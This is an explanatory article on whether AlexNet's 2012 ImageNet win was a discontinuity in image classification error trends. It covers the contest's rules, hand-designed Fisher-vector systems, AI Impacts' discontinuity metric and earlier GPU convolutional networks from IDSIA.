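# AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet result as a break in image classification error trends

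## The ImageNet contest and what counts as a break in a trend

AlexNet is a computer program that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it, under the team name SuperVision, in the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). This yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet failed to name the right category for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for the 2011 winner, a team from Xerox Research Centre Europe. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, reports both figures.

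Error had already fallen between 2010 and 2011, so some further drop was to be expected in 2012. That drop counts as a discontinuity if it was worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The organisers call 2012 a turning point, which can cover three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the drop itself was unusually large, that error fell faster in the years afterwards, and that the result surprised the field.

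AlexNet's error is also reported as 15.3%. The official results (ImageNet, 2012) list that figure for a second SuperVision entry, which used extra training images from the wider ImageNet collection. The 16.4% entry used only the images that every team received, so it is the fair comparison with 25.8%.

### The database and the contest

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on it in 2006, when most AI researchers were trying to improve their programs rather than the data the programs learned from. She and her colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "German shepherd" below "sheepdog" and "sheepdog" below "dog". Russakovsky and colleagues report that by August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 of these sets.

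To fill a category, ImageNet's builders typed its synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the builders added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the pictures with a definition and pick out those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on the category, since it might take five people to confirm that a cat is Burmese but far fewer to confirm that it is a cat.

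Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. Later estimates put the error rate for the contest's validation labels at over 6%. Either way, all teams in a given year were scored against the same faulty labels.

The contest used a subset of this collection. Its closest model was PASCAL VOC, an older yearly competition that in 2010 had 20 categories and 19,737 images; the first ILSVRC had 1,000 categories and more than 1.4 million images. The organisers chose the categories so that none contained another: a list that included "German shepherd" could not also include "dog". They divided the images into a training set for programs to learn from, a validation set for teams to check their work, and a test set for the final score. The list of categories changed from year to year, though the sizes of the sets stayed nearly the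 same.

| Year | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Changes to the 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 50,000 | 150,000 | first list |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 321 new |
| 2012 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 90 replaced by dog breeds |

The 25.8% and the 16.4% therefore come from slightly different tests. Russakovsky and colleagues treat the years as comparable because the scale stayed the same. The limited evidence suggests that the 2012 test was, if anything, harder, so the new list of categories probably did not help AlexNet. The organisers' workshop slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010), place dogs among the five hardest groups of categories that year, with an average error of 62% over all entries. The Xerox laboratory, which had won with 25.8% in 2011, scored 27.1% in 2012 in a joint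 entry with the French institute INRIA, although its researchers rated their new training procedure about 2% better than the old one.

The organisers withheld the correct answers for the test images during each contest. They later published the answers for 2010, but not for 2011 or 2012. According to the timetable in ImageNet (2012), teams received the labelled training images in June and the unlabelled test images on 10 July, and had until 30 September to upload a text file of predictions for the organisers to score. The organisers had considered releasing the answers and letting teams score themselves, but this would have left too much room for overfitting, since a team could adjust its program until it did well on those particular photographs without improving on new ones. Chance also had little effect on the result, because with 100,000 test images the choice of photographs would typically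 shift a score by 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points, and the gap was 9.4 points.

### Five guesses per image

The contest's main measure was top-5 error. For each test image a program submitted up to five categories in order of confidence, and the image counted as correct if any of the five matched the label. Write Cᵢ for the correct label of image i and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ for the five guesses. Let d be 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it does not. Over N test images,

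error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

The minimum over j is 0 if any guess matches, so the sum counts the images for which all five guesses are wrong.

Top-1 error is the share of images on which a program's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share on which the right label is not among its first five guesses. For example, a program might label ten photographs and get four right on its first guess. On three more, the right label is among its second to fifth guesses, and on the last three, none of the five guesses is right. Its top-1 error is then 6/10, or 60%, and its top-5 error is 3/10, or 30%.

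The organisers allowed five guesses per photograph because, with more than a million photographs to label, they marked only one object in each. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A program that answers "apple" is right about the picture, and it cannot tell which fruit the labellers chose. Under the contest's first rules (ImageNet, 2010), the program could name both without penalty.

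Berg and colleagues report that the best error in 2010 was 28% with five guesses and 47% with one. Allowing five guesses does not make the test trivial, since five random picks out of 1,000 categories would miss 99.5% of the time, and nearly every entry did badly on some categories. The average top-5 error across all 2010 entries was 12% for odometers and 92% for logwood, a kind of tree.

In 2010 and 2011 the organisers also calculated a "hierarchical" error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it in 2012, along with top-1 error, because all three measures ranked the teams in the same order. That was a sound reason to pick the winner by the simplest measure, but the size of the winner's lead could still differ between measures. The 25.8% and 16.4% are top-5 error rates, so they show the size of the jump on that measure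 only.

### Neural networks, convolution and GPUs

Before 2012, the strongest entries worked in two stages. Researchers devised a way to describe an image as a list of numbers, and a fairly simple program then learned to use those descriptions to tell categories apart. AlexNet, a neural network, learned both stages together, starting from the raw colour values of the pixels.

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs 1, 0 and 2 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. The unit then applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Without such a rule, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. In a network for the contest, the last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category,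 and the five highest outputs become the five guesses.

The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. During training the computer runs labelled photographs through the network and compares the outputs with the correct labels. It works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts it in that direction. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. Deep learning is the same procedure in a network with many layers. AlexNet had 60 million weights, according to its makers, and the contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs. With some fifty weights per photograph, a network can come close to memorising its examples, which is another form of overfitting.

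A convolutional network needs fewer weights than an ordinary one. In an ordinary layer, every unit has a weight for every input, so a single unit that looks at a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels needs 120,000 weights. A convolutional layer instead slides small filters, say 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image, and each filter keeps the same weights at every position. A filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives 0 on an evenly lit patch and 30 where black pixels (value 0) on the left meet bright ones (value 10) on the right. It therefore detects vertical edges anywhere in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to the map of edges and can respond to corners or curves, and later layers can respond to larger patterns. Nobody writes these filters by hand; the network learns them in training, along with its other weights.

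All this takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few operations at a time, very quickly, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw images on a screen, does the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits a neural network well. The SuperVision team trained its network on two GPUs in about a week.

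### Measuring a jump in years

For a definition of "discontinuity" that yields a number, this case has an obvious source in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the working rules of a research group that collects historical cases in order to judge how suddenly AI might advance. The group takes the rate at which some record had been improving, asks how many years of progress at that rate the new result represents, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

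size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose the longest range of any electric ferry was 100 km in 2000 and 125 km in 2005, a rate of 5 km a year. In 2006 a new ferry reaches 185 km. The extra 60 km equals twelve years of progress at the earlier rate, but only one year has passed, so the discontinuity is eleven years. If the same ferry had instead appeared in 2017, with no improvement since 2005, the discontinuity would be zero. By this definition, a leap after a long stall does not count if it only returns the record to the old trend.

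AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years' progress a moderate discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more a large one. It estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive.

The phrase "earlier rate" is ambiguous. The ferry's two early records fit a straight line, but they fit a curve that grows by about 4.6% a year equally well. On that curve, the step from 125 to 185 km represents 8.8 years of progress rather than twelve, and the discontinuity shrinks to about eight years, below the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts leaves the choice to the researcher's judgement but leans towards the percentage curve in unclear cases. It also reserves the word "robust" for a jump away from a trend that was already well established, because a point off the line is not surprising if the earlier data did not establish the line. AI Impacts measures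 a discontinuity only when there are at least two earlier data points, and its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* had exactly two, the 2010 and 2011 contests.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A record can also depart from its old trend without a sudden jump, if the yearly gain rises and stays higher. The two invented series below both gain 2 points a year up to year 4.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
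|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| Series B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 | 36 |

Series A jumps 14 points in year 5, a discontinuity of six years, and then returns to the old rate of 2 points a year. Series B gains 5 points in year 5, which puts it only a year and a half ahead of trend, but it keeps gaining 5 points every year. Both reach 36 in year 8, where the old rate would have led to 24, so someone who compared only years 4 and 8 could not tell them apart. If these rates continued, series A would reach 44 by year 12 and series B would reach 56.

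After a single fast year, it is hard to tell at the time whether progress has made a one-time jump or started a faster trend. AI Impacts waits for two fast years in a row before it treats the faster pace as the new trend.

Real records show both jumps ahead of trend and changes in the rate of progress, sometimes together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put the airspeed record nineteen years ahead of trend in 1956, and that the average gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year at the same point. The average gain in the land speed record rose even more sharply just after the first jet-propelled car, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but the record has no discontinuity of more than ten years when treated as a single straight-line trend. When the investigation splits the same record into several shorter trends,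 it finds four discontinuities of between 12 and 25 years.

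## Hand-designed features and the error rate in 2010 and 2011

The 2010 and 2011 winners, with error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, both used the two-stage approach. Their programs cut each photograph into small patches, described each patch with a formula that researchers had written, combined the descriptions into one long list of numbers, and passed that list to 1,000 simple classifiers, one per category.

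### Describing patches

The program first covers the photograph with thousands of overlapping patches of several sizes, then turns each patch into a short list of numbers called a local descriptor. The best-known descriptor is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe described in full in 2004. At every pixel, the program measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction. It divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and adds up the changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Brightening the whole photograph by a fixed amount leaves these numbers unchanged, because the descriptor uses only differences between pixels.

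SIFT captures edges and shapes, and local binary patterns (LBP) capture texture. LBP compares each pixel in a patch with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each darker one, which gives an eight-digit code. It then counts how often each of the 256 possible codes occurs in the patch. Some teams added colour descriptors.

A classifier needs one fixed-length list of numbers for the whole photograph, so the next step combines the descriptors. For years the usual method was the bag of visual words. A program groups a large sample of descriptors into clusters, called "visual words". It then assigns each descriptor in a new photograph to the nearest cluster and counts how many fall into each. Course slides from INRIA (2012) put the typical length of the resulting list at 1,000 to 4,000 numbers. The counts don't preserve each descriptor's exact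 position within its cluster.

### The Fisher vector

Perronnin and Dance adapted the Fisher vector to images in 2007. It keeps some of the information that the count loses. Its vocabulary is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes how descriptors are distributed across photographs in general, using N overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Cloud i has a mean μᵢ, a spread σᵢ and a weight wᵢ, which is the share of descriptors it accounts for. In 2010 the team from Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) fitted 256 such clouds to a million descriptors without using labels.

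Suppose a photograph has T descriptors x₁ to x_T, and γₜ(i) is the probability that descriptor t came from cloud i. The Fisher vector contains two quantities for each cloud:

mean part = 1/(T√wᵢ) × Σₜ γₜ(i) × (xₜ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

spread part = 1/(T√(2wᵢ)) × Σₜ γₜ(i) × [(xₜ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² − 1]

Suppose each descriptor is a single number, and a cloud has mean 10, spread 2 and weight 1/4. A photograph has four descriptors, and two of them, 12 and 14, certainly belong to this cloud. The mean part is 1/(4 × 0.5) × (1 + 2) = 1.5, and the spread part is 1/(4 × 0.71) × (0 + 3), or about 1.06. In a second photograph, the two descriptors are 8 and 12. These are one spread below and one spread above the mean, so both parts are 0. A bag of visual words would give the two photographs the same entry for this cloud, because each has two of its four descriptors there.

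The Fisher vector is a gradient that shows how the means and spreads of the model would have to change to fit a photograph better. Perronnin, Liu and colleagues (2010) explained that descriptors following the general distribution cancel out, so the vector describes an image by its differences from other images. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, shows that the bag of visual words is the special case in which only the weights of the model's Gaussian clouds may change.

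Real descriptors have many numbers, and the formulas apply to each number separately. XRCE first shortened every descriptor to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The team then computed a separate Fisher vector for each of eight regions of the image, such as the top third or one quadrant, and joined them end to end to keep some information about layout. The resulting list had 2 × 64 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 numbers.

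XRCE raised accuracy considerably with two further adjustments. It replaced each number with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the original sign, which evens out a list with a few large values and many near zero. It then rescaled every list, treated as a vector, to the same length. Without this rescaling, an object that filled the frame and the same object seen from far away would have very different vectors, because the second photograph contains more background.

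### One classifier per category

The last stage is a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It computes a score for each category the way a single unit of a neural network does, with one learned weight for every number in the list. Training adjusts the weights until photographs of the category score higher than other photographs by a margin.

The winners of PASCAL VOC in 2007 and 2008 used non-linear SVMs, which are more flexible than linear ones, but the computation needed to train them grows between the square and the cube of the number of training images. PASCAL VOC 2007 had about 5,000 training images and ILSVRC 2010 had about 250 times as many, so the same approach would have needed at least 60,000 times as much computation. The computation for a linear SVM grows only in proportion to the number of images, but a linear SVM can separate the categories only if the list of numbers describing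 each image is long and informative enough.

Researchers chose the patches, the descriptor formulas, the number of Gaussians in the mixture model, the image regions and the Fisher formulas by hand. The program fitted the mixture model and learned how to shorten the descriptors without using labels. Labels affected only the classifier weights. With 1,000 categories and 262,144 numbers per image, XRCE's 2010 system learned about 262 million of these weights for each type of descriptor, over four times as many weights as AlexNet had. They were all in a single final layer, so classification errors during training could not change how the system described a patch.

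### Why longer vectors paid off

In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* (2011), Sánchez and Perronnin tested how the best vector length depends on the amount of training data. They varied the number of clouds from 16 to 256, which changed the length from 2,048 to 32,768 numbers. They trained on two collections of roughly a million images each, the ILSVRC 2010 set and photos from 18 Flickr groups that each matched a PASCAL VOC category. They scored the Flickr classifiers by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones.

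| Training data | Measure | 2,048 numbers | 32,768 numbers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC, 10 categories | top-5 accuracy | 97.5 | 98.2 | 0.7 |
| ILSVRC, 1,000 categories | top-5 accuracy | 32.7 | 46.2 | 13.5 |
| Flickr, at most 100 images per category | mean average precision | 35.1 | 39.9 | 4.8 |
| Flickr, all 926,000 images | mean average precision | 44.5 | 55.7 | 11.2 |

The ILSVRC rows are weaker evidence than they look. With ten categories, five random guesses are right half the time, and the short vectors already scored 97.5%, which left at most 2.5 points to gain. The longer vector removed 28% of the short vector's errors with ten categories and 20% with 1,000. The Flickr rows do not have this problem, because the categories stay the same and only the number of images grows. Going from 45,000 to 926,000 training images added 0.6 points with the short vector and 5.3 with the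 long one.

Longer feature vectors benefit more from extra training photographs because a linear classifier has one weight per number in the vector. A classifier with 2,048 weights soon stops improving as examples are added, while one with 32,768 can still learn finer distinctions if there are enough photographs. ImageNet was much larger than earlier collections, so teams that could handle very long vectors had an advantage.

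Storage was the obstacle to using Fisher vectors at this scale. Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink put the Fisher vectors for the 2010 contest's images at 1.4 terabytes for each type of descriptor in *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, their slides on the contest entry. Sánchez and Perronnin later found that a machine with 16 processing units could use only one at a time, because the others were waiting for data from the disk.

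They tried two ways to shrink the vectors. The first, a hash kernel, adds together numbers that a fixed random rule sends to the same slot. It lost accuracy quickly, and an eightfold reduction lowered the score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 58.3 to 55.2. The second, product quantisation, cuts the vector into groups of, say, eight numbers. The program learns 256 typical patterns for each group and stores only the index of the closest one, which takes one byte instead of 32. This 32-fold reduction lowered the score by only one point, from 58.3 to 57.3. Adding one bit per cloud to mark those with no descriptors from the image saved about half the remaining space. The ILSVRC training set then took up 20 gigabytes and fitted into the machine's memory, all 16 units could work at once, and training the 1,000 classifiers took about five and a half hours.

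Once the storage requirements were manageable, Sánchez and Perronnin could build much larger systems. The table gives their results on the 2010 test photographs, with accuracy converted to error.

| System | Numbers per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT, 256 clouds, whole image only | 32,768 | 53.8% |
| SIFT, 256 clouds, 8 regions, compressed | 262,144 | 43.9% |
| SIFT, 1,024 clouds, 4 regions, ten times as many patches, longer training | about 524,000 | 32.1% |
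| The same, averaged with a second system based on colour | twice about 524,000 | 25.7% |

The third row changes several things at once, so its 11.8 points cannot all be attributed to the vector's length. The fourth row changes only one thing. Training took about three and a half days per descriptor type on one machine with 16 processors, or about a week for both if run one after the other, as long as AlexNet's training took.

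### The 2010 contest

Eleven teams submitted 35 entries in 2010. ImageNet's list of results includes a short description of each entry, and the table shows each team's best entry.

| Team | Top-5 error | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| NEC Labs, University of Illinois and Rutgers (NEC-UIUC) | 28.2% | SIFT and LBP, two encodings, linear SVM |
| XRCE | 33.6% | Fisher vectors, linear SVM |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | several kinds of hand-designed features |
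| University of California, Irvine | 46.6% | SIFT and colour, 400 training images per category |
| MIT | 54.4% | many features joined together |
| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | 58.3% | weighted comparison of SIFT descriptors |
| LIG Grenoble | 60.7% | nearest neighbours |
| IBM and Georgia Tech | 70.1% | nearest neighbours |
| National Institute of Informatics (NII), Tokyo | 74.2% | colour LBP |
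| SRI International | 75.1% | sparse linear model |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 98.8% | SIFT and other descriptors, naive Bayes |

Russakovsky and colleagues instead give 78.7% for the Harbin team. A second entry from NII has the same score, so the figure may have been copied from the wrong row when the history was compiled. The discrepancy does not affect the top of the table.

The gap between second and third place was 11 points, twice the gap between first and second. Only the two leading teams combined very long vectors with linear classifiers trained on the whole set. Lower-ranked teams used methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a new photograph by finding the most similar training photographs. The sixth of the eleven teams was wrong on more than half of the photographs, even with five guesses for each. Berg and colleagues reported an 80% error for their own baseline.

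NEC-UIUC owed its lead to combining two encodings. Weilin (2016), in *LSVRC Winners 2010*, a summary of the winning teams' slides, identifies them as local coordinate coding, which writes each descriptor as a mixture of a few nearby visual words, and super-vector coding, which also records how far the descriptor lies from its word, much as a Fisher vector does. The resulting vectors had between 82,000 and 262,000 numbers. The team's error was 34.6% with one encoding, slightly worse than XRCE's, and 28.2% with both. Sánchez and Perronnin later gained the same 6.4 points by adding colour to SIFT. Much of the progress at the top of the contest in these years thus came from averaging different descriptions of the same photograph, which took roughly twice the computation.

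### The 2011 contest

Only four teams entered the classification task in 2011, and NEC-UIUC was not among them. Three of the four, including the winner, XRCE, had also competed in 2010.

| Team | 2010 | 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRCE | 33.6% | 25.8% | −7.8 |
| University of Amsterdam and University of Trento | – | 31.0% | – |
| University of Tokyo (ISI) | 44.6% | 36.0% | −8.6 |
| NII, Tokyo | 74.2% | 50.5% | −23.7 |

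The 2011 winner had the same structure as the 2010 winner, but used colour where NEC-UIUC had used LBP, and Fisher vectors where NEC-UIUC had used its two encodings. Weilin reports that the 2011 vectors were about half a million numbers long, roughly double XRCE's own figure for 2010. ImageNet (2011) lists the team's talk as "Compressed Fisher vectors for Large Scale Visual Recognition", and compression made the extra length practical. The improvement came from more clouds and longer vectors, and the final classifier was still a linear SVM.

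The Amsterdam and Trento team, which came second in classification, won the contest's new trial task, in which a program also had to draw a box around the object. Its system for that task used the older visual words method with SIFT descriptors computed on colour images, and the team trained the classifier on a GPU. The contest therefore had a GPU-trained entry with hand-designed features a year before AlexNet.

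The best error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, but every laboratory that entered in both years improved by at least three times as much. XRCE's error fell by 7.8 points, of which 5.4 closed its 2010 gap to NEC-UIUC, which did not enter in 2011. A trend line through the winning scores uses the 2.4-point drop. That is the right figure for a record, but it depends heavily on one very good entry in 2010 and on which teams took part in 2011.

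The change in test photographs between the years does not explain the small drop. Sánchez and Perronnin's best system, which came from the same laboratory as the 2011 winner and had much the same design, had 25.7% error on the 2010 test photographs, while the winner had 25.8% on the 2011 ones. The best published error on the 2010 photographs therefore fell from 28.2% to 25.7%, or 2.5 points, almost the same as the drop between the two contests. The correct labels for the 2010 photographs were public by then, but Sánchez and Perronnin tuned their system on the separate validation set.

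### What researchers expected

In their 2010 slides, Sánchez and colleagues at Xerox concluded that linear classifiers and compression would let the Fisher vector scale to very large image collections, and that more data helped. On PASCAL VOC 2010, their system came ninth using only the images supplied by the organisers, scoring 61.2 against the winner's 73.8. Adding a million Flickr photographs, labelled with their group names, raised the score to 68.3. The Fisher vector was average on a small benchmark but strong on a large one, so it was reasonable to expect further gains as collections grew.

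A year later Sánchez and Perronnin argued that storage was becoming a central problem for large-scale classification. Their method's first guess was correct for 16.7% of images across 10,184 ImageNet categories, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier result. These researchers expected further progress from longer vectors, better compression and more images, though they did not forecast an error rate for any future contest. The best hand-designed entries of 2012 still relied on Fisher vectors.

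The results gave little reason to expect neural networks to do well. Harbin's was the only 2010 entry whose description mentions one. The team used the network to shorten its descriptors before a different kind of classifier predicted the labels, and the entry did barely better than chance.

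## Convolutional networks on GPUs before the 2012 contest

Outside ImageNet, a Swiss laboratory won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012 with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. Engineers had been using convolutional networks to read handwriting since the late 1980s.

### LeNet, 1989 to 1998

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a series of convolutional networks, now known as LeNet, to read handwritten digits. In 1989 LeCun compared several small networks on 480 black-and-white drawings of digits, using 320 for training and 160 for testing. An ordinary network with one layer between input and output had 3,214 separate weights and classified 87.0% of the test drawings correctly. A network with two convolutional layers classified 98.4% correctly with only 1,060 separate weights. It had 5,194 connections, but each filter used the same weights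 wherever it was applied. Having fewer weights made the network less able to memorise the small training set.

In 1989, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network on handwritten zip code digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. The network had 9,760 weights, and training on 7,291 digits took three days on a workstation. After rejecting about 9% of the test digits as too uncertain, it misread 1% of the rest. LeNet-5, the best-known version, followed in 1998 with about 60,000 weights. It learned from the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, which became a standard benchmark. By 2001, machines using a similar network read an estimated 20 million cheques a day, about a tenth of all those written in the United States.

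LeNet already had most of the parts of the later networks, including pooling layers, which shrink a convolutional layer's output map by dividing it into small blocks and replacing each block with one number. LeNet used a kind of average, while later networks usually took the largest value, which is called max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps a strong response wherever it falls within the block, so moving the object by a pixel or so often leaves the pooling layer's output unchanged.

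### Why photographs were harder

LeNet's success with digits did not carry over to photographs of objects. Digit images are fairly uniform, with one dark character centred on a light background. Photographs of chairs differ in the kind of chair, the angle, the lighting and the background, so a network needs many more examples to learn which differences to ignore, and for most of the 2000s these were not available. LeNet-5 had about one labelled MNIST digit per weight, whereas a network of the same size trained on the 5,000 training photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 would have had one photograph for every twelve weights. A network of that size would probably have been too small for the task anyway.

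Hand-designed features needed fewer labeled images because researchers had built some of the knowledge into the formulas. With SIFT, for example, the classifier doesn't have to learn to ignore overall brightness.

In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), the Swiss group of Cireşan, Meier and colleagues showed the trade-off by training convolutional networks on two sets of images. NORB contains pictures of toys, with many views of each toy but only five different toys per category in the training set. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. The researchers tried adding copies of the images shifted by up to 5%, and a fixed, hand-designed filter that brings out contrast.

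| Training | Error on NORB | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 7.9% | 28.9% |
| With shifted copies | 4.7% | 20.3% |
| With shifted copies and the contrast filter | 2.5% | 21.4% |

The contrast filter nearly halved the error on NORB, where the network trained on few different objects, and slightly raised it on CIFAR-10, where it trained on thousands. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed, but the result fits the view that hand-designed features helped most when varied examples were scarce.

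Some researchers tried to get around the shortage of labelled images with unsupervised pretraining. They first trained a network on unlabelled images, for example by having it reconstruct its own input, and then adjusted it on the smaller labelled set. By 2010 many thought deep networks needed this step to train well.

### The first networks on GPUs

Computing power was the other obstacle. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that until 2007, training a network on a GPU meant rewriting the calculation as graphics operations. A few people did so. In *2011*, a history of his own group's work, Schmidhuber (2021) credits Oh and Jung with a twentyfold speed-up for an ordinary network in 2004, and Chellapilla, Puri and Simard with a fourfold speed-up for a shallow convolutional network in 2006.

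In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, which let programmers write more ordinary code for its GPUs. By 2009 Rajat Raina and two colleagues had trained a non-convolutional network with 100 million weights on GPUs up to 70 times as fast as on a conventional processor. Dan Cireşan, who started on his own program in 2008, recalls in an interview for NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight* that he wrote all the code himself because no existing library could handle convolutional networks.

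Cireşan worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. In 2010 the group trained a large network without convolution on MNIST, using only labelled digits and slightly distorted copies of them, with no unsupervised pretraining. The network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%, which was a record at the time.

### The speed-up at IDSIA

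IDSIA's convolutional program, by Cireşan and colleagues, followed in January 2011. Earlier GPU versions had fixed the shape of the network to suit the chip, but this one let the user choose the number of layers, the size of the filters and how the layers connected. It ran just over ten times as fast as an optimised version on a conventional processor for small networks, and more than sixty times as fast for the largest. One pass through the training images with the largest network took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on the processor.

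The group used the extra speed to run far more experiments. It trained its best type of NORB network 100 times from random starting weights, with about five passes through the data each time. That would take about twelve days on one GPU and two years on one CPU. The error varied by chance from 1.7% for the best network to 3.7% for the worst.

Speed also made deeper networks practical. On MNIST the error fell from 1.02% with two hidden layers to 0.55% with three, 0.38% with four and 0.35% with seven. The deeper networks were also wider, so depth may not explain all of the gain.

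### Four contests in 2011 and 2012

IDSIA first won a contest in May 2011, for reading scanned Chinese handwriting. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) report that every entry in the previous contest, in 2010, had used traditional methods, and that deep learning came to dominate the later ones. The IDSIA group also tested its method on a standard collection of 3,755 characters, with about 939,000 training images. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports an error of 6.5%, compared with 10.0% for the best earlier method. All the earlier methods tested on that collection had used hand-designed features. One pass through the images took 3.4 hours on a GPU, and the group estimated that training on a conventional processor would have taken more than a year.

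The second win, in August 2011, was in a contest to recognise German traffic signs. The organisers had taken 51,840 pictures of 43 kinds of sign from video recorded in a moving car. More than twenty teams entered an online round, and the organisers invited the best to a final at a conference in San Jose, California. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports the final results, which the table gives as error rates.

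| Entry | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | 25 convolutional networks, averaged | 0.54% |
| Best of the human volunteers | – | 0.78% |
| Average of 32 human volunteers | – | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun | one convolutional network | 1.69% |
| CAOR | decision trees on hand-designed features | 3.86% |
| Organisers' baseline | linear classifier on hand-designed features | 4.32% |

The runner-up was also a convolutional network, from LeCun's group. The best entry with hand-designed features made seven times as many mistakes as IDSIA's. In the online round, IDSIA had combined its convolutional networks with other networks trained on hand-designed features. It dropped those for the final because adding more convolutional networks worked better. Training all 25 convolutional networks took 37 hours on four GPUs.

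IDSIA's lead of 0.24 percentage points over the best human is less certain. It is statistically significant if each picture counts as a separate test (p = 0.014), but the 12,630 test pictures show only 421 signs, each pictured thirty times as the car approached it. A single overexposed sign caused more than 15% of IDSIA's mistakes. IDSIA's lead over the entries with hand-designed features is large enough that these repeated pictures hardly matter.

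The other two contests, in 2012, used medical and biological images. The first was in segmentation, where a program decides which structure each pixel belongs to. In the second, which ended on 10 September, programs had to find dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue. IDSIA won with an F1 score of 0.78, and the runner-up scored 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cells and false alarms.

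### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

In his history, Schmidhuber calls the IDSIA network "DanNet", after Cireşan, and credits it with starting the "deep CNN [convolutional neural network] revolution". He argues that AlexNet was a similar network that came after DanNet had won four contests in a row. AlexNet added a different activation function and a way of reducing overfitting, but he thinks neither was needed to win contests. He says the important step was making known methods fast enough on GPUs.

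The dates support him. The last of the four contests ended 20 days before the ImageNet deadline of 30 September 2012, and Schmidhuber (2012) was publicising the earlier wins that March. The AlexNet paper describes its two-GPU layout as "somewhat similar" to IDSIA's. But IDSIA was not the first to train such networks on GPUs either. Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, agrees that the group published its method a year before AlexNet, and traces convolutional networks on GPUs to 2006 work by Chellapilla and colleagues.

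One objection is that IDSIA's contests were easier, with smaller images or fewer categories. The table compares three IDSIA results with AlexNet's. The last column gives the share of the earlier system's errors that each new system avoided.

| Task | Categories | Input numbers per image | Best other system | New system | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 841 | 0.39% | 0.23% | 41% |
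| Traffic signs | 43 | 6,912 | 1.69% | 0.54% | 68% |
| Scanned Chinese characters | 3,755 | 2,304 | 10.0% | 6.5% | 35% |
| ImageNet contest, 2012 | 1,000 | 150,528 | 25.8% | 16.4% | 36% |

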